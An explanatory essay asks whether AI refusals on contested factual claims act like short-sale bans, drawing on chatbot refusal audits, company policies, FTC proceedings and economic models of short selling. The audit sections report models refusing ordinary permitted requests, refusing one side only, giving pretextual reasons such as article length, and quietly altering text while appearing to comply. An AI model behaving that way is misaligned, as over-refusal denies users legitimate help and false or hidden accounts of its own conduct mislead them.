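# Do AI restrictions on contested claims behave like short-sale bans?

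## What is being compared?

A short-sale ban is a rule that stops investors from betting that a share will fall in price. Regulators usually impose one for a limited time during a crisis. An AI restriction is a rule or a trained habit that keeps an AI system from arguing for a certain claim when a user asks. Some people argue that the two do the same kind of damage. A share can stay overpriced when investors who doubt it cannot bet against it, and a mistaken belief might last longer when people who doubt it cannot get help from the software they use to search and write.

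### Short sales and price discovery

Suppose a share trades at $100 and an investor thinks it is worth much less. The investor borrows one share and sells it for $100. If the price falls to $70, the investor buys a share at that price, returns it to the lender and keeps the $30 difference, minus costs. If the price rises to $130 instead, the investor loses $30.

The *Investor Bulletin* on short sales from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, describes the costs of short selling. The lender, typically a brokerage firm, charges interest on the loan, and the short seller owes the lender any dividend the company pays in the meantime. Someone who buys a share for $100 can lose at most $100, but a short seller's losses have no limit, because the price can in theory keep rising. Some short sellers don't think the shares are overpriced and only want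 to protect themselves against a fall in shares they own.

Short selling matters even to people who never do it because it contributes to price discovery, the process by which trading moves a price to reflect what investors know. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. An analyst who works out that a company's accounts are wrong can sell her shares if she owns any. If she owns none, a short sale is the most direct way for her to move the price to reflect what she knows. If she can't sell short, she can only stay out of the market, which affects the price much less than selling would.

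In the United States, for example, the SEC (2008) prohibited short sales in 799 financial companies on 19 September 2008, during the financial crisis. The order took effect immediately and ran until 2 October, and the agency could extend it to no more than 30 days in total. Investors could still buy these shares, and people who owned them could still sell. On 21 September, the SEC (2008) confirmed an exception for dealers in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share), who could go on selling short as part of that business.

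The SEC wrote that short selling "contributes to price efficiency" in normal conditions. It justified the ban by arguing that bank shares were falling for reasons unrelated to what the banks were worth, and that banks are unusually vulnerable to falling share prices because they depend on the confidence of the firms they trade with.

### From prices to beliefs

Credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 100%. The "belief market" is a metaphor for the way public credence in a claim rises and falls as people argue for and against it. Suppose a study links a common food additive to memory loss, and news readers come to think, on average, that the link is 80% likely. A statistician then notices that the researchers counted some patients twice. She publicises the error and average credence drops to 30%, so she has done roughly what a short seller does. If nobody had been able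 to publicise the error, credence might have stayed near 80% until a larger study failed to find the effect.

| | Share market | Belief market |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | Share price | Public credence in a claim |
| Who pushes it down | Short seller | Critic of the claim |
| What gets in the way | Short-sale ban | AI restriction on the critic's case |
| What corrects it in the end | Later earnings | Later evidence |

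A prediction market is a real market in contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and trades at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Traders lose money when they are wrong, and each contract has a rule for deciding who won. The belief market, by contrast, has no contracts, most people lose nothing by holding a mistaken belief, and some disputes never get settled.

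Arguing for a claim also means arguing against its denial. In this comparison, a person who argues that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory is in effect selling short the claim that it spread naturally from animals. An AI system that will not make the case for a laboratory origin would therefore be propping up the natural-origin claim.

### What an AI restriction can look like

Refusal is the plainest form of restriction, but it can be hard to spot. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways 16 models turned down harmful requests. Some refusals were explicit and others implicit, and a model can also quietly reinterpret a request as a harmless one and answer that instead. The researchers judged each response by whether it delivered what the user asked for, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or agree to help and then don't.

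The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found the same variety when it asked 10 large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) for political criticism (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). Some refusals were a single short sentence, while others cited law, policy or safety at length. Some models, told to answer yes or no, gave both sides about equal space and never chose. Some wrote a "satirical" poem that contained no criticism. The Board counted all of these as refusals.

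The answer that gives both sides and no verdict is close to hedging, which means surrounding a claim with so many caveats or opposing points that little of it is left. Hedging is harder to judge than refusal because the evidence sometimes calls for the caveats, but comparing answers helps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests for political bias by asking for opposite arguments on the same topic, for instance that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare and that it weakens it. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, the company then checks whether the two answers are equally detailed, whether each acknowledges counterarguments and whether the model refuses either request. If only one side gets heavy caveats, they probably come from the model's tendencies more than from the evidence.

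A model can also leave something out of a fluent, confident answer. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, call this "soft censorship" and distinguish it from "hard" censorship, where the model openly declines to answer. Their example is a description of Joseph Stalin that omits the accusations of genocide. They detected such omissions by asking many models about the same political figures and looking for points that most models mentioned and one did not. This method cannot catch an omission that all the models share, and a user with only one answer cannot make the comparison at all.

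Besides writing for users, AI systems can judge what other people have written. The Oversight Board notes that social media companies increasingly use LLMs to moderate posts. A moderation system may remove a post or leave it up with a warning label. Removal is a stronger restriction than a chatbot's refusal to help, because a critic can still write the argument without the chatbot but loses the audience if the post is removed. Removing a post is like cancelling a short sale. Refusing to help write it is more like a broker declining to lend the share, which matters less if other brokers will lend it.

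There may be fewer independent brokers than there seem to be, because companies can build many different products on the same foundation model, a large AI model. In the Oversight Board's example, one model might run its maker's chatbot, a bank's customer service tool and an independent developer's writing app, and the bank or the developer may find a built-in restriction hard to override. A speaker featured by Big Think similarly worried that limits built into AI by a few companies would spread to search, email and word processing. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, go further and write that refusals subtly shape public discourse. That is plausible, but their audit tracks refusals, which cannot show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

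### Which disputes count

The comparison only makes sense for contested empirical claims, meaning claims of fact on which informed people disagree or the evidence is still changing. One example is the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. In an early test described to Big Think, a team used 268 prompts to ask popular chatbots for arguments for and against disputed positions, including on this topic. Most of the chatbots refused often.

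The same test included requests for posts for and against the participation of trans people in women's sports. That is mainly a dispute about values. It has factual parts, such as how much physical advantage remains after hormone treatment, but no measurement can determine how to weigh fairness against inclusion. The last row of the table is therefore empty for this dispute. It is hard to say what would count as an error when no later evidence could show that public opinion had been "overpriced".

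Hazardous instructions fall outside the comparison for another reason. Someone who asks how to build a bomb is not disputing a claim, and a refusal does not change how strongly the public believes one. AI companies also make this distinction. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduces revised rules for how the company's models should behave, says that a model should never give detailed bomb-making instructions, but encourages thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions.

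### One side or both

A short-sale ban restricts only one side of the market. It stops pessimists who own no shares from selling, while optimists can keep buying. When an exchange halts all trading in a share, it stops both sides, and everyone knows that the last price shown is old.

AI restrictions can also be one-sided or two-sided. A one-sided restriction blocks arguments for only one side of a dispute. For example, a system might write an essay arguing that COVID-19 spread from animals but refuse to write one arguing that it leaked from a laboratory. If the system refuses both essays, the restriction is two-sided. Only a one-sided restriction resembles a short-sale ban. A two-sided restriction is closer to a trading halt because it withholds help from everyone. It may well favour whatever people already believed, but it doesn't skew new arguments toward one side.

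An AI system can restrict one side of a contested claim without refusing any questions, for example by hedging only when the user asks for the unpopular side.

A user also cannot tell from a single answer which kind of restriction is at work, and the model's own explanation may mislead. The Oversight Board found models that declined to write a protest flyer against Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named world leaders, but would write the same flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles III. A rule stated as two-sided was therefore applied to only one side. These requests were for political criticism, not claims of fact, but a user can test restrictions on factual claims the same way, by asking for both sides and comparing the answers. Developers have accepted something like a standard of equal treatment for politics, at least in writing. OpenAI's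 *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction".

### Where the comparison comes from

The belief that truth does well in open competition is much older than AI. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued against silencing even false opinions. US Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes put the idea in economic terms in 1919, writing in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States* that society does better through "free trade in ideas". The metaphor of a "marketplace of ideas" began with that dissent, although the legal scholar Zhang points out in *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas* that Holmes did not use the phrase. On the usual account, people offer opinions, listeners compare them, and the bad ones lose their following. This requires plentiful and varied information. Zhang reports that scholars now agree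 the ideal is hard to achieve.

Holmes's market is a market for goods. A baker who sells bad bread goes out of business because customers don't buy it, and nobody has to bet against the bread. Houses are different, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), because nobody can borrow a particular house, sell it and later return an identical one. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives a hypothetical example in which 10% of investors expect house prices to soar and 90% expect a crash. The 10% keep bidding against each other, so prices go up anyway. The other 90% can decline to buy, but that does not bring prices down. Overpriced houses can therefore stay overpriced, whereas buyers bid up underpriced ones. Economists have built formal models of markets with this defect.

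A missing critic matters a lot if a claim keeps its standing until somebody attacks it, but less if people drop weak claims simply because they find them unconvincing.

In a 2021 column for the investment publication Advisor Perspectives, fund managers Neil and John Ramsey explicitly linked short selling to speech. They were writing while shares in the video-game retailer GameStop were soaring. They argued that banning short sellers makes a company look more valuable than it is, and that silencing political dissidents does the same for ideas. In both cases, they said, the victims are bystanders without the time or expertise to work out the truth. "Price discovery and public debate have similar dynamics", they wrote. They gave no evidence for the claim about public debate, and their main example fits only loosely because a squeeze, not a ban, had driven the short sellers out of GameStop.

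The column does not mention AI, but Zhang applies Holmes's marketplace of ideas to chatbots and recommends training them to present competing viewpoints, each with sufficient justification. Adding short sellers to the analogy gives a more specific, falsifiable prediction. If AI systems block the case against a disputed factual claim but allow the case for it, public confidence in the claim should stay higher than the evidence warrants, then drop when later evidence comes in. The question is whether this happens and whether the effect is large enough to matter.

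## Which disputed claims do AI systems restrict today?

An AI restriction can keep public confidence in a claim too high only if AI systems refuse to help people argue against it. Companies publish rules on contested topics, and researchers have sent models thousands of test prompts to see what they refuse. Most of the tests are about politics. They found many refusals, some of which fell more heavily on one side, but they include very little about disputed facts such as the origin of COVID-19.

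### What company rules ask for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's "formal framework" for how its models should behave. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules in the February 2025 version. They include "Assume an objective point of view", present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and treat no topic as off limits, except where a separate set of safety rules applies. Under these rules, a model should give a neutral account if a user asks whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, but write a one-sided essay if the user requests one.

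Models don't always follow such rules. When OpenAI published that version, it reported that its models followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system from the previous May, but still had a lot of room for improvement.

Anthropic says Claude should represent several perspectives on questions without an empirical or moral consensus. The Oversight Board found that Claude models often responded to requests for a political opinion with facts or a range of views. Limiting this approach to questions without a consensus is a problem if critics are like short sellers, who are most useful when nearly all investors agree and are wrong. Where nearly all experts agree, Claude may present only one perspective unprompted. Users can still ask for the other side, and Anthropic tests for bias by requesting opposite arguments on the same topic, which presupposes that Claude will write them.

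Other companies have published less or have different priorities. xAI, which makes Grok, says it aims to "maximize" user control. The Board knew of no public effort by Google comparable to Anthropic's.

For disputed facts, rules against misinformation probably matter more than rules about neutrality. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, compared the usage policies of eight AI companies. All except xAI prohibited misinformation or disinformation. xAI only asked users not to mislead people about the nature and source of its models' output. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba banned misinformation without defining it. Anthropic had the most detailed definition, which included false or misleading information on "medical, health or science issues". Google reserved the right to make exceptions, for example on educational or scientific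 grounds, but did not explain how it would decide them.

A ban on misinformation is one-sided by design, because it blocks only the side of a dispute that someone has judged false. If a company wrongly classed the laboratory-leak hypothesis as misinformation, its policy would restrict one side of an open question, and misinformation is defined so vaguely that users could hardly know in advance. These policies are instructions to customers, though, and a model may refuse more or less than its maker's policy requires.

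Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues think companies should treat a question differently from a request for help. If a user asks whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, they think the model can reasonably give the most reliable information or a range of views. If the user wants a social media post arguing that the virus did leak, they think a refusal should meet the standards of international human rights law, which does not permit restricting information simply because it is false. Those standards don't bind private companies, although Google, Anthropic and Meta have publicly committed to them.

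### Requests to argue one side

In February 2024, researchers at The Future of Free Speech asked six leading AI systems for the main arguments behind controversial statements, such as that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States, and for Facebook posts supporting and countering them. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts, according to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. They were generally willing to write for one side but not the other, though the researchers had only anecdotal evidence of this. Such one-sided refusals would make an AI restriction resemble a short-sale ban.

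These results are now out of date. For the 2025 edition, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent the same 64 prompts to eight newer models between 26 August and 10 September. In 24 prompts they asked for the arguments behind a position, and in the other 40 for a Facebook post promoting one. Topics included responsibility for the war in Ukraine, Taiwan's sovereignty, systemic racism in the United States and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory in China. The table gives the share of prompts each model accepted.

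| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | All prompts, 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
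| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

The refusal rate averages about 17% across the eight models. Google's and Anthropic's models accepted roughly twice the share of prompts they had accepted in 2024, but the comparison is inexact because the researchers had since added prompts. The six American and French models answered every request for arguments, and their only refusals were of requests for Facebook posts. A critic using one of those six could get the case for an unpopular position but might have to write the post herself.

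The researchers tested both sides of the dispute over the origin of COVID-19, but they report acceptance rates only by model and by type of request, so readers can't tell whether models were more willing to write that the virus leaked from a laboratory or that it didn't. Many of the other topics, such as whether reparations for racism are warranted, mix facts with values. The results also don't measure hedging, because the researchers counted a prompt as accepted even if the model added counterarguments to what the user wanted. They submitted each prompt once, in English. With 40 posts per model, a single refusal changes a score by 2.5 percentage points.

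A companion study by Princeton University researchers asked models for social media posts opposing a particular viewpoint, and some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time, according to The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025). A broker who did the same would buy the shares that a client had asked to sell short, pushing the price up instead of down. Most users would notice the reversal, but a program that generates and publishes posts automatically might not. The think tank's summary does not identify the models or the viewpoints, so it is unclear whether any of the viewpoints were disputed claims of fact.

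### Criticism of governments

The Oversight Board ran a much larger test, of political criticism and opinion. In March 2026 it put seven requests to 10 models from six companies. It made each request about four targets in each of 10 places: a named leader, an office such as the presidency, an institution such as the ruling party, and the government in general. The Board repeated every combination five times, for a total of 14,000 attempts, and 13,524 of them produced a usable response. Human reviewers labelled a sample of responses as refused or fulfilled, and the Board used those labels to build automatic classifiers for the rest. On a new sample, the classifiers agreed with people 97% of the time.

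The Board chose five places where laws against criticising the authorities are actively enforced (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five where such laws don't exist or are rarely enforced (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). When the Board asked models for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, they refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the permissive ones. The user appeared to be in Australia, where none of the five restrictive governments' laws apply.

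Refusal rates varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about restrictive places and 16% of those about permissive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, and Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% and 1%. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter in both groups, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Someone who wanted a flyer against Xi Jinping could therefore get one easily if she knew which model to ask.

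The Board asked only for critical flyers and poems, not flattering ones. Its results show that models refuse to criticize some governments more often than others, but not that the restriction is one-sided, because a model that refuses to attack Xi might also refuse to write propaganda for him.

The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether a leader or government had done a good job, whether the user should support that leader or government, and whether there were good reasons to protest. Models refused 41% of the time, whether the government was permissive or restrictive. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting against restrictive ones. When advising against these protests, they often mentioned the legal and physical risks to protesters and seldom said anything good about the government.

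Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi. Yet whenever it gave an opinion on supporting a leader or institution in a restrictive country, the answer was no, nearly always on human rights grounds. Its refusals therefore can't have simply shielded these governments from negative opinions.

Nobody outside the companies knows what causes the differences. The Board suggests training data, the process of shaping a model's behaviour, deliberate restrictions or some combination. Some refusals seem to reflect foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the king. But legal restrictions can't explain Taiwan, a democracy where Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Perhaps Claude models treated anything to do with Taiwan as sensitive. The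 Board warns that its results may not hold for updated versions of the models, whether from Anthropic or other companies.

### Refusals that come and go

AI restrictions can appear without announcement, and Dai and colleagues built a system to detect them. Every two weeks in the summer of 2025, they asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles related to 421 social issues. They wanted text with a neutral tone, so that a refusal would probably reflect the subject and not the style.

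Models rarely refused to repeat articles. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the time, DeepSeek's chatbot about 2.5% and GPT-4.1 3.9%. The 3.9% is partly misleading, because GPT-4.1 cited the article's length in 70% of its refusals. Length was not always the real reason, since GPT-4.1 called an article on China's persecution of the Uyghurs too long to repeat but repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

Some refusal rates changed suddenly, which the averages don't show. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's rose to 30% shortly afterwards. Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion medication at the time. The researchers mention the coincidence but call any link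 speculative.

To check whether the rise was due to chance, the researchers repeated some of the prompts 100 times. GPT-4.1 refused the article "History of abortion" every time and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, but never refused an unrelated article about skilled workers. It would hardly have refused an article about abortion's opponents so often if it favoured one side of the debate, so this looks more like a two-sided restriction. GPT-5's refusals mentioned medical instructions and dosages, which would make them restrictions on hazardous instructions, and those are outside this comparison.

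Some of GPT-5's other refusals are more relevant to disputed facts. It declined to repeat an article on "tech bros" because it contained recent claims about real people that the model could not verify. It also refused to repeat an article listing people accused of sexual misconduct after the Harvey Weinstein scandal, because the allegations might be defamatory, and offered a neutral overview instead. A rule against repeating unverified claims mostly hinders accusers, even though it seems to treat both sides alike, because a new allegation is usually unverified, while the assumption that the person did nothing wrong needs no verification. Such a rule would work a little like a short-sale ban on reputations if models applied it consistently, but the researchers found that GPT-5 repeated many articles about public figures and recent events without objection.

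GPT-5's lower refusal rate also somewhat overstates its improvement. OpenAI has been moving from outright refusals towards "safe completions", in which the model gives as much help as it can within its safety rules. Dai and colleagues found models that substituted or removed parts of the text while appearing to comply, a practice they regard as deceptive, and they left these cases out of the refusal rate. Refusal rates may therefore have fallen since 2024 partly because models help more and partly because they refuse less openly.

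### Chinese models

The clearest restrictions on particular subjects are in models from China. In the 2025 tests by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, only DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models refused to list the arguments for a position, and all of their refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the Uyghurs, Taiwan or Xi's consolidation of power. Dai and colleagues labelled some articles as sensitive in China. DeepSeek's chatbot refused about 31% of these in both English and Chinese, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

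In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for less obvious omissions. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed and asked the model DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could compare the two. For 12 topics (1.9%), R1 returned an error message or a blank. For another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II or internet censorship in Iran.

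The researchers also had another DeepSeek model, V3, write answers from R1's reasoning, and compared them with R1's own answers. R1's answers tended to leave out references to transparency, government accountability and people organising for change, and they occasionally contained more language in line with state propaganda. An edited answer is closer to a one-sided restriction than a refusal is, because the user still gets the official side. But V3 may leave out some of the same things, since it is also DeepSeek's model, and the comparison would miss those omissions.

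This study also comes closest to giving results on scientific subjects. R1 showed no detectable censorship on the 22 topics about technology and science. The three groups of topics it censored most were legal institutions, politics and ideology, and history. The largest group, 103 topics on COVID-19 and public health, was not among them. But the researchers selected topics because censors had removed articles about them, and a removed article might concern a disputed fact, a protest or an embarrassing official. None of the studies described here gives separate results for the two sides of a scientific or medical dispute.

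Models made outside China also refuse some requests to criticise China's government or others like it. In the Oversight Board's test, DeepSeek's two models refused 30% and 35% of requests for critical material about the restrictive places, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick and far less than Claude Sonnet 4.

### Pressure from governments

Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", as Dai and colleagues note. No other major government openly prescribes an ideology for chatbots. The Chinese rule probably explains much of what researchers found in DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but Qiu and colleagues point out that a model could also pick up omissions from its training text, since Chinese censors have already removed a great deal from the Chinese internet.

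Democratic governments can encourage restrictions without requiring them. The Future of Free Speech argues that the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act encourage companies to restrict contentious but lawful content by threatening penalties for failing to reduce "systemic risk". It raises similar concerns about South Korea's strict defamation rules. These arguments are plausible, but confirming them would require evidence that models refuse more often after such a law takes effect, or more often for users in the places it covers.

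In the United States, the federal government says it has pushed in the opposite direction. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", restricted federal contracts to models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". The order also names ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Some of these involve contested empirical claims. Researchers disagree, for instance, about how much unconscious bias affects behaviour. A company that wanted federal contracts might make its model treat both sides equally or make it reluctant to argue that unconscious bias matters, but only the first would be neutral.

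A second order, in December 2025, extended the effort beyond government contracts. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to explain how the law against deceptive business practices applies when developers alter a model's output to comply with state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC approved a draft 2–0 and released it on 1 July 2026. The main state law it targets is Colorado's AI Act, which in the FTC's view could force companies to manipulate outputs in secret, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

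The FTC argues that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to be objective and accurate. A company that distorts its system's outputs for an undisclosed ideological purpose may therefore be deceiving them, even if it never publishes a false advertisement. The company could keep its restrictions as long as it told users about them in a prominent disclaimer. The Oversight Board also wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction, company policy or government request has influenced an answer, though it is mainly worried about distortion by governments.

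Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Their technical objection is that no undistorted model exists. A model first learns statistical patterns from a huge collection of text, but at that stage it has little practical use. Its developers then train it to answer questions, partly using people's judgements about which answers are better. Every stage involves choices, so there is no original "accurate" version for a regulator to restore. This argument is convincing for a model as a whole, but less so for particular claims. The groups accept that an individual fact in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, and a researcher can compare how a model treats two sides of a dispute without knowing what a perfectly neutral model would look like.

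Their main objection is that the First Amendment protects developers' decisions about what a model will write, much as it protects a newspaper's editorial decisions. They argue that the FTC may punish specific false statements that harm consumers but may not supervise accuracy in general. They also doubt that the FTC would be neutral. In its draft, the FTC warns about developers who correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts or who pursue "so-called 'equity'", but it gives no matching examples from the other side of politics. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal with the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress reduced the agency's powers.

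The groups also ask what a different administration might do with the same authority. A future FTC could decide that a model's treatment of vaccine safety or climate science "suppressed accuracy" and demand a redesign or a disclaimer. Developers might then stop their models from arguing the side that the agency disliked, and the government would have created the kind of one-sided restriction on a factual claim that it meant to prevent. This has not happened. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 7 July. Public comments closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the Register still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date.

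## What should happen when doubters cannot act?

Tests of AI systems show what the systems refuse, but not how the refusals affect anyone's beliefs. Economists have studied the equivalent question about shares since the 1970s. In their models, a market works differently when pessimists cannot sell short, but the effect on the price varies. In some models the price ends up too high. In others it is right on average but adjusts slowly to bad news, and it can even end up too low. Much depends on whether the remaining investors realise that the pessimists are missing.

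### When only optimists set the price

The economist Edward Miller made the best-known argument in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977). He started from the fact that investors disagree about what a share is worth. *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (Bart and Masse, 1981) summarised his conclusion as being that the price reflects the expectations of only the most optimistic minority of potential investors.

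Suppose 100 investors value a share at amounts spread evenly from $50 to $150, with an average of $100. There are 20 shares, and each investor can trade at most one. If nobody can sell short, the 20 most optimistic investors end up owning all the shares. The price is about $130, which is what the least optimistic of these 20 thinks a share is worth. At $120, about 30 investors would want the 20 shares and would bid the price up. The 80 investors without a share think $130 is too much, but they can only refuse to buy.

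If each doubter can short one share, 80 people want to short at $130 and only 20 want to buy, so the price falls. It stops at $90, where 60 people want to buy and 40 want to short. The 60 buyers hold the 20 original shares plus the 40 that short sellers have borrowed and sold. The ban therefore adds $40 to the price.

Free short selling doesn't make the price equal to the average opinion either. At $100, 50 people would buy and 50 would short, leaving no buyers for the 20 original shares. The price has to fall to $90 before there are enough buyers for every share.

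The size of the effect depends on how much investors disagree and how many doubters the ban stops:

| Who can sell short | Price if valuations run from $50 to $150 | Price if valuations run from $90 to $110 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $130 | $106 |
| Half of the doubters | $103 | $101 |
| All of the doubters | $90 | $98 |

When investors nearly agree, the ban adds only $8 to the price. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* (Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu, 2006) found this pattern in real shares. Shares were overvalued when investors disagreed and short selling was difficult, but not systematically when only one of these was true.

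If only half of the doubters can act, the price still falls most of the way, from $130 to $103, so a restriction that stops only some critics may do much less damage than a complete ban.

For a ban to produce an optimists' price, a minority of investors must also be able to own the whole company. If 60 shares existed instead of 20, the price under a ban would be $90, which is below the average valuation, though still $20 higher than with free short selling.

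The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that investors learn nothing from each other. Someone who pays $130 never asks why 80 other people declined to. Beber and Pagano (2011), in *Short-Selling Bans around the World*, call Miller's prediction "mechanical" and note that it fails if investors account for the missing pessimists.

### When traders allow for the missing pessimists

A short-sale ban is public, so investors can adjust for it. Diamond and Verrecchia (1987), in *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information*, compare the ban to a referendum in which people can vote yes or abstain, but cannot vote no. If the motion passes whenever yes votes outnumber no votes, the rule favours the yes side. But organisers who know about the restriction can require a fixed number of yes votes instead, which could remove the bias. Diamond and Verrecchia argue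 that traders make a similar correction. They know that some pessimists can't sell, so they treat a lack of trading as a bad sign.

In their model, a share will turn out to be worth either $1 or nothing, with equal probability, so its price starts at 50 cents. Informed traders know which. Uninformed traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Both groups trade with a dealer, who cannot tell them apart or distinguish a short sale from an ordinary sale. She knows how common each kind of trader is. Competition from other dealers forces her to set each price equal to what the share is worth on average, given everything she has seen.

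In Diamond and Verrecchia's numerical example, there is a 50% chance in each period that someone wants to trade. Half of all traders are informed, and half already own a share. With free short selling, a purchase raises the price to 75 cents, a sale lowers it to 25 cents, and a period without trade leaves it at 50 cents.

Under a ban, purchases and sales move the price by the same amounts as before. But sales happen in one period in eight instead of one in four, and the banned short sales become periods without trade. A period without trade is now slightly bad news, because someone might have known the share was worthless but been unable to sell. In the model, it lowers the price from 50 to 45 cents.

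The price can therefore move to 75 cents (with probability 1/4), 25 cents (1/8) or 45 cents (5/8). The average price is 50 cents, the same as the share's average value, so the ban causes no overpricing.

The ban still slows the price's move toward the asset's true value, because the dealer can't tell whether a quiet period is ordinary or reflects a pessimist who wants to sell but can't. Even good news takes longer to reach the price, because quiet periods now pull the price down when nothing is wrong, but the delay is worse for bad news. When the true value becomes public, the price has further to move.

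Diamond and Verrecchia cite a study by Lloyd-Davies and Canes (1978) that fits this prediction. It followed stock analysts' recommendations, which went privately to clients first and later appeared in a *Wall Street Journal* column. Sell recommendations moved prices less than buy recommendations did while they were private, but more once the newspaper published them.

A share can also look overpriced when it isn't. If the last trade was at 75 cents and nobody has traded for a long time, the last recorded price will still be 75 cents, even if traders have since become more pessimistic and nobody would pay that now. Similarly, the latest article about a scientific claim may be several years old and enthusiastic, while specialists have since developed doubts that they haven't published. A reader who takes the article as current opinion will be too confident, even if the specialists are not.

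The results change if short selling is costly instead of prohibited. Diamond and Verrecchia consider a rule that makes short sellers wait for the proceeds of a sale. The wait deters uninformed people who need cash, but not informed people who expect the price to collapse. The remaining sales are more informative, so each one lowers the price to about 17 cents instead of 25, and the price reflects bad news sooner than with no restriction. They doubt that this effect dominates in practice, since real costs also deter some people who have useful information.

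A chatbot's refusal likewise makes a claim harder to publish without preventing it. If refusals mainly deter people who know little about the subject and wanted a quick post, public debate may lose very little. It could lose much more if they deter a nurse who has noticed a dangerous side effect but struggles to write about it in English. By the model's logic, a count of refusals isn't enough to judge how much debate loses without some idea of whom they deter.

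### When bad news comes out all at once

In *Differences of Opinion, Short-Sales Constraints, and Market Crashes* (2003), Harrison Hong and Jeremy Stein explain how hidden pessimism could turn a small fall into a crash. Their model has two groups of investors who have different information and cannot sell short. Like Miller's investors, each group relies on its own information and pays too little attention to the other's. The model also has arbitrageurs, rational traders who can sell short and profit from correcting mistaken prices. They keep the price right on average, but they don't know everything the pessimists know.

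Suppose one fund values a share at $120 and another values it at $70. The second fund stays out of the market, so arbitrageurs can tell that it is less optimistic than the first but not by how much. Then the first fund gets bad news and starts selling. Arbitrageurs expect the second fund to buy as the price falls, but it doesn't buy at $110, $100 or $90. Each time, they learn that its information is worse than they had assumed, and they lower their own valuations. The price falls by much more than the first fund's bad news would justify.

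The pessimists' information comes out when the optimists lose confidence, even if the ban is still in place, because other traders then find out what the pessimists would be willing to pay. Beber and Pagano describe this as accumulated negative information surfacing only when the market begins to drop. Good news doesn't accumulate in the same way, since optimists can buy at any time. Large falls should therefore be more common than large rises.

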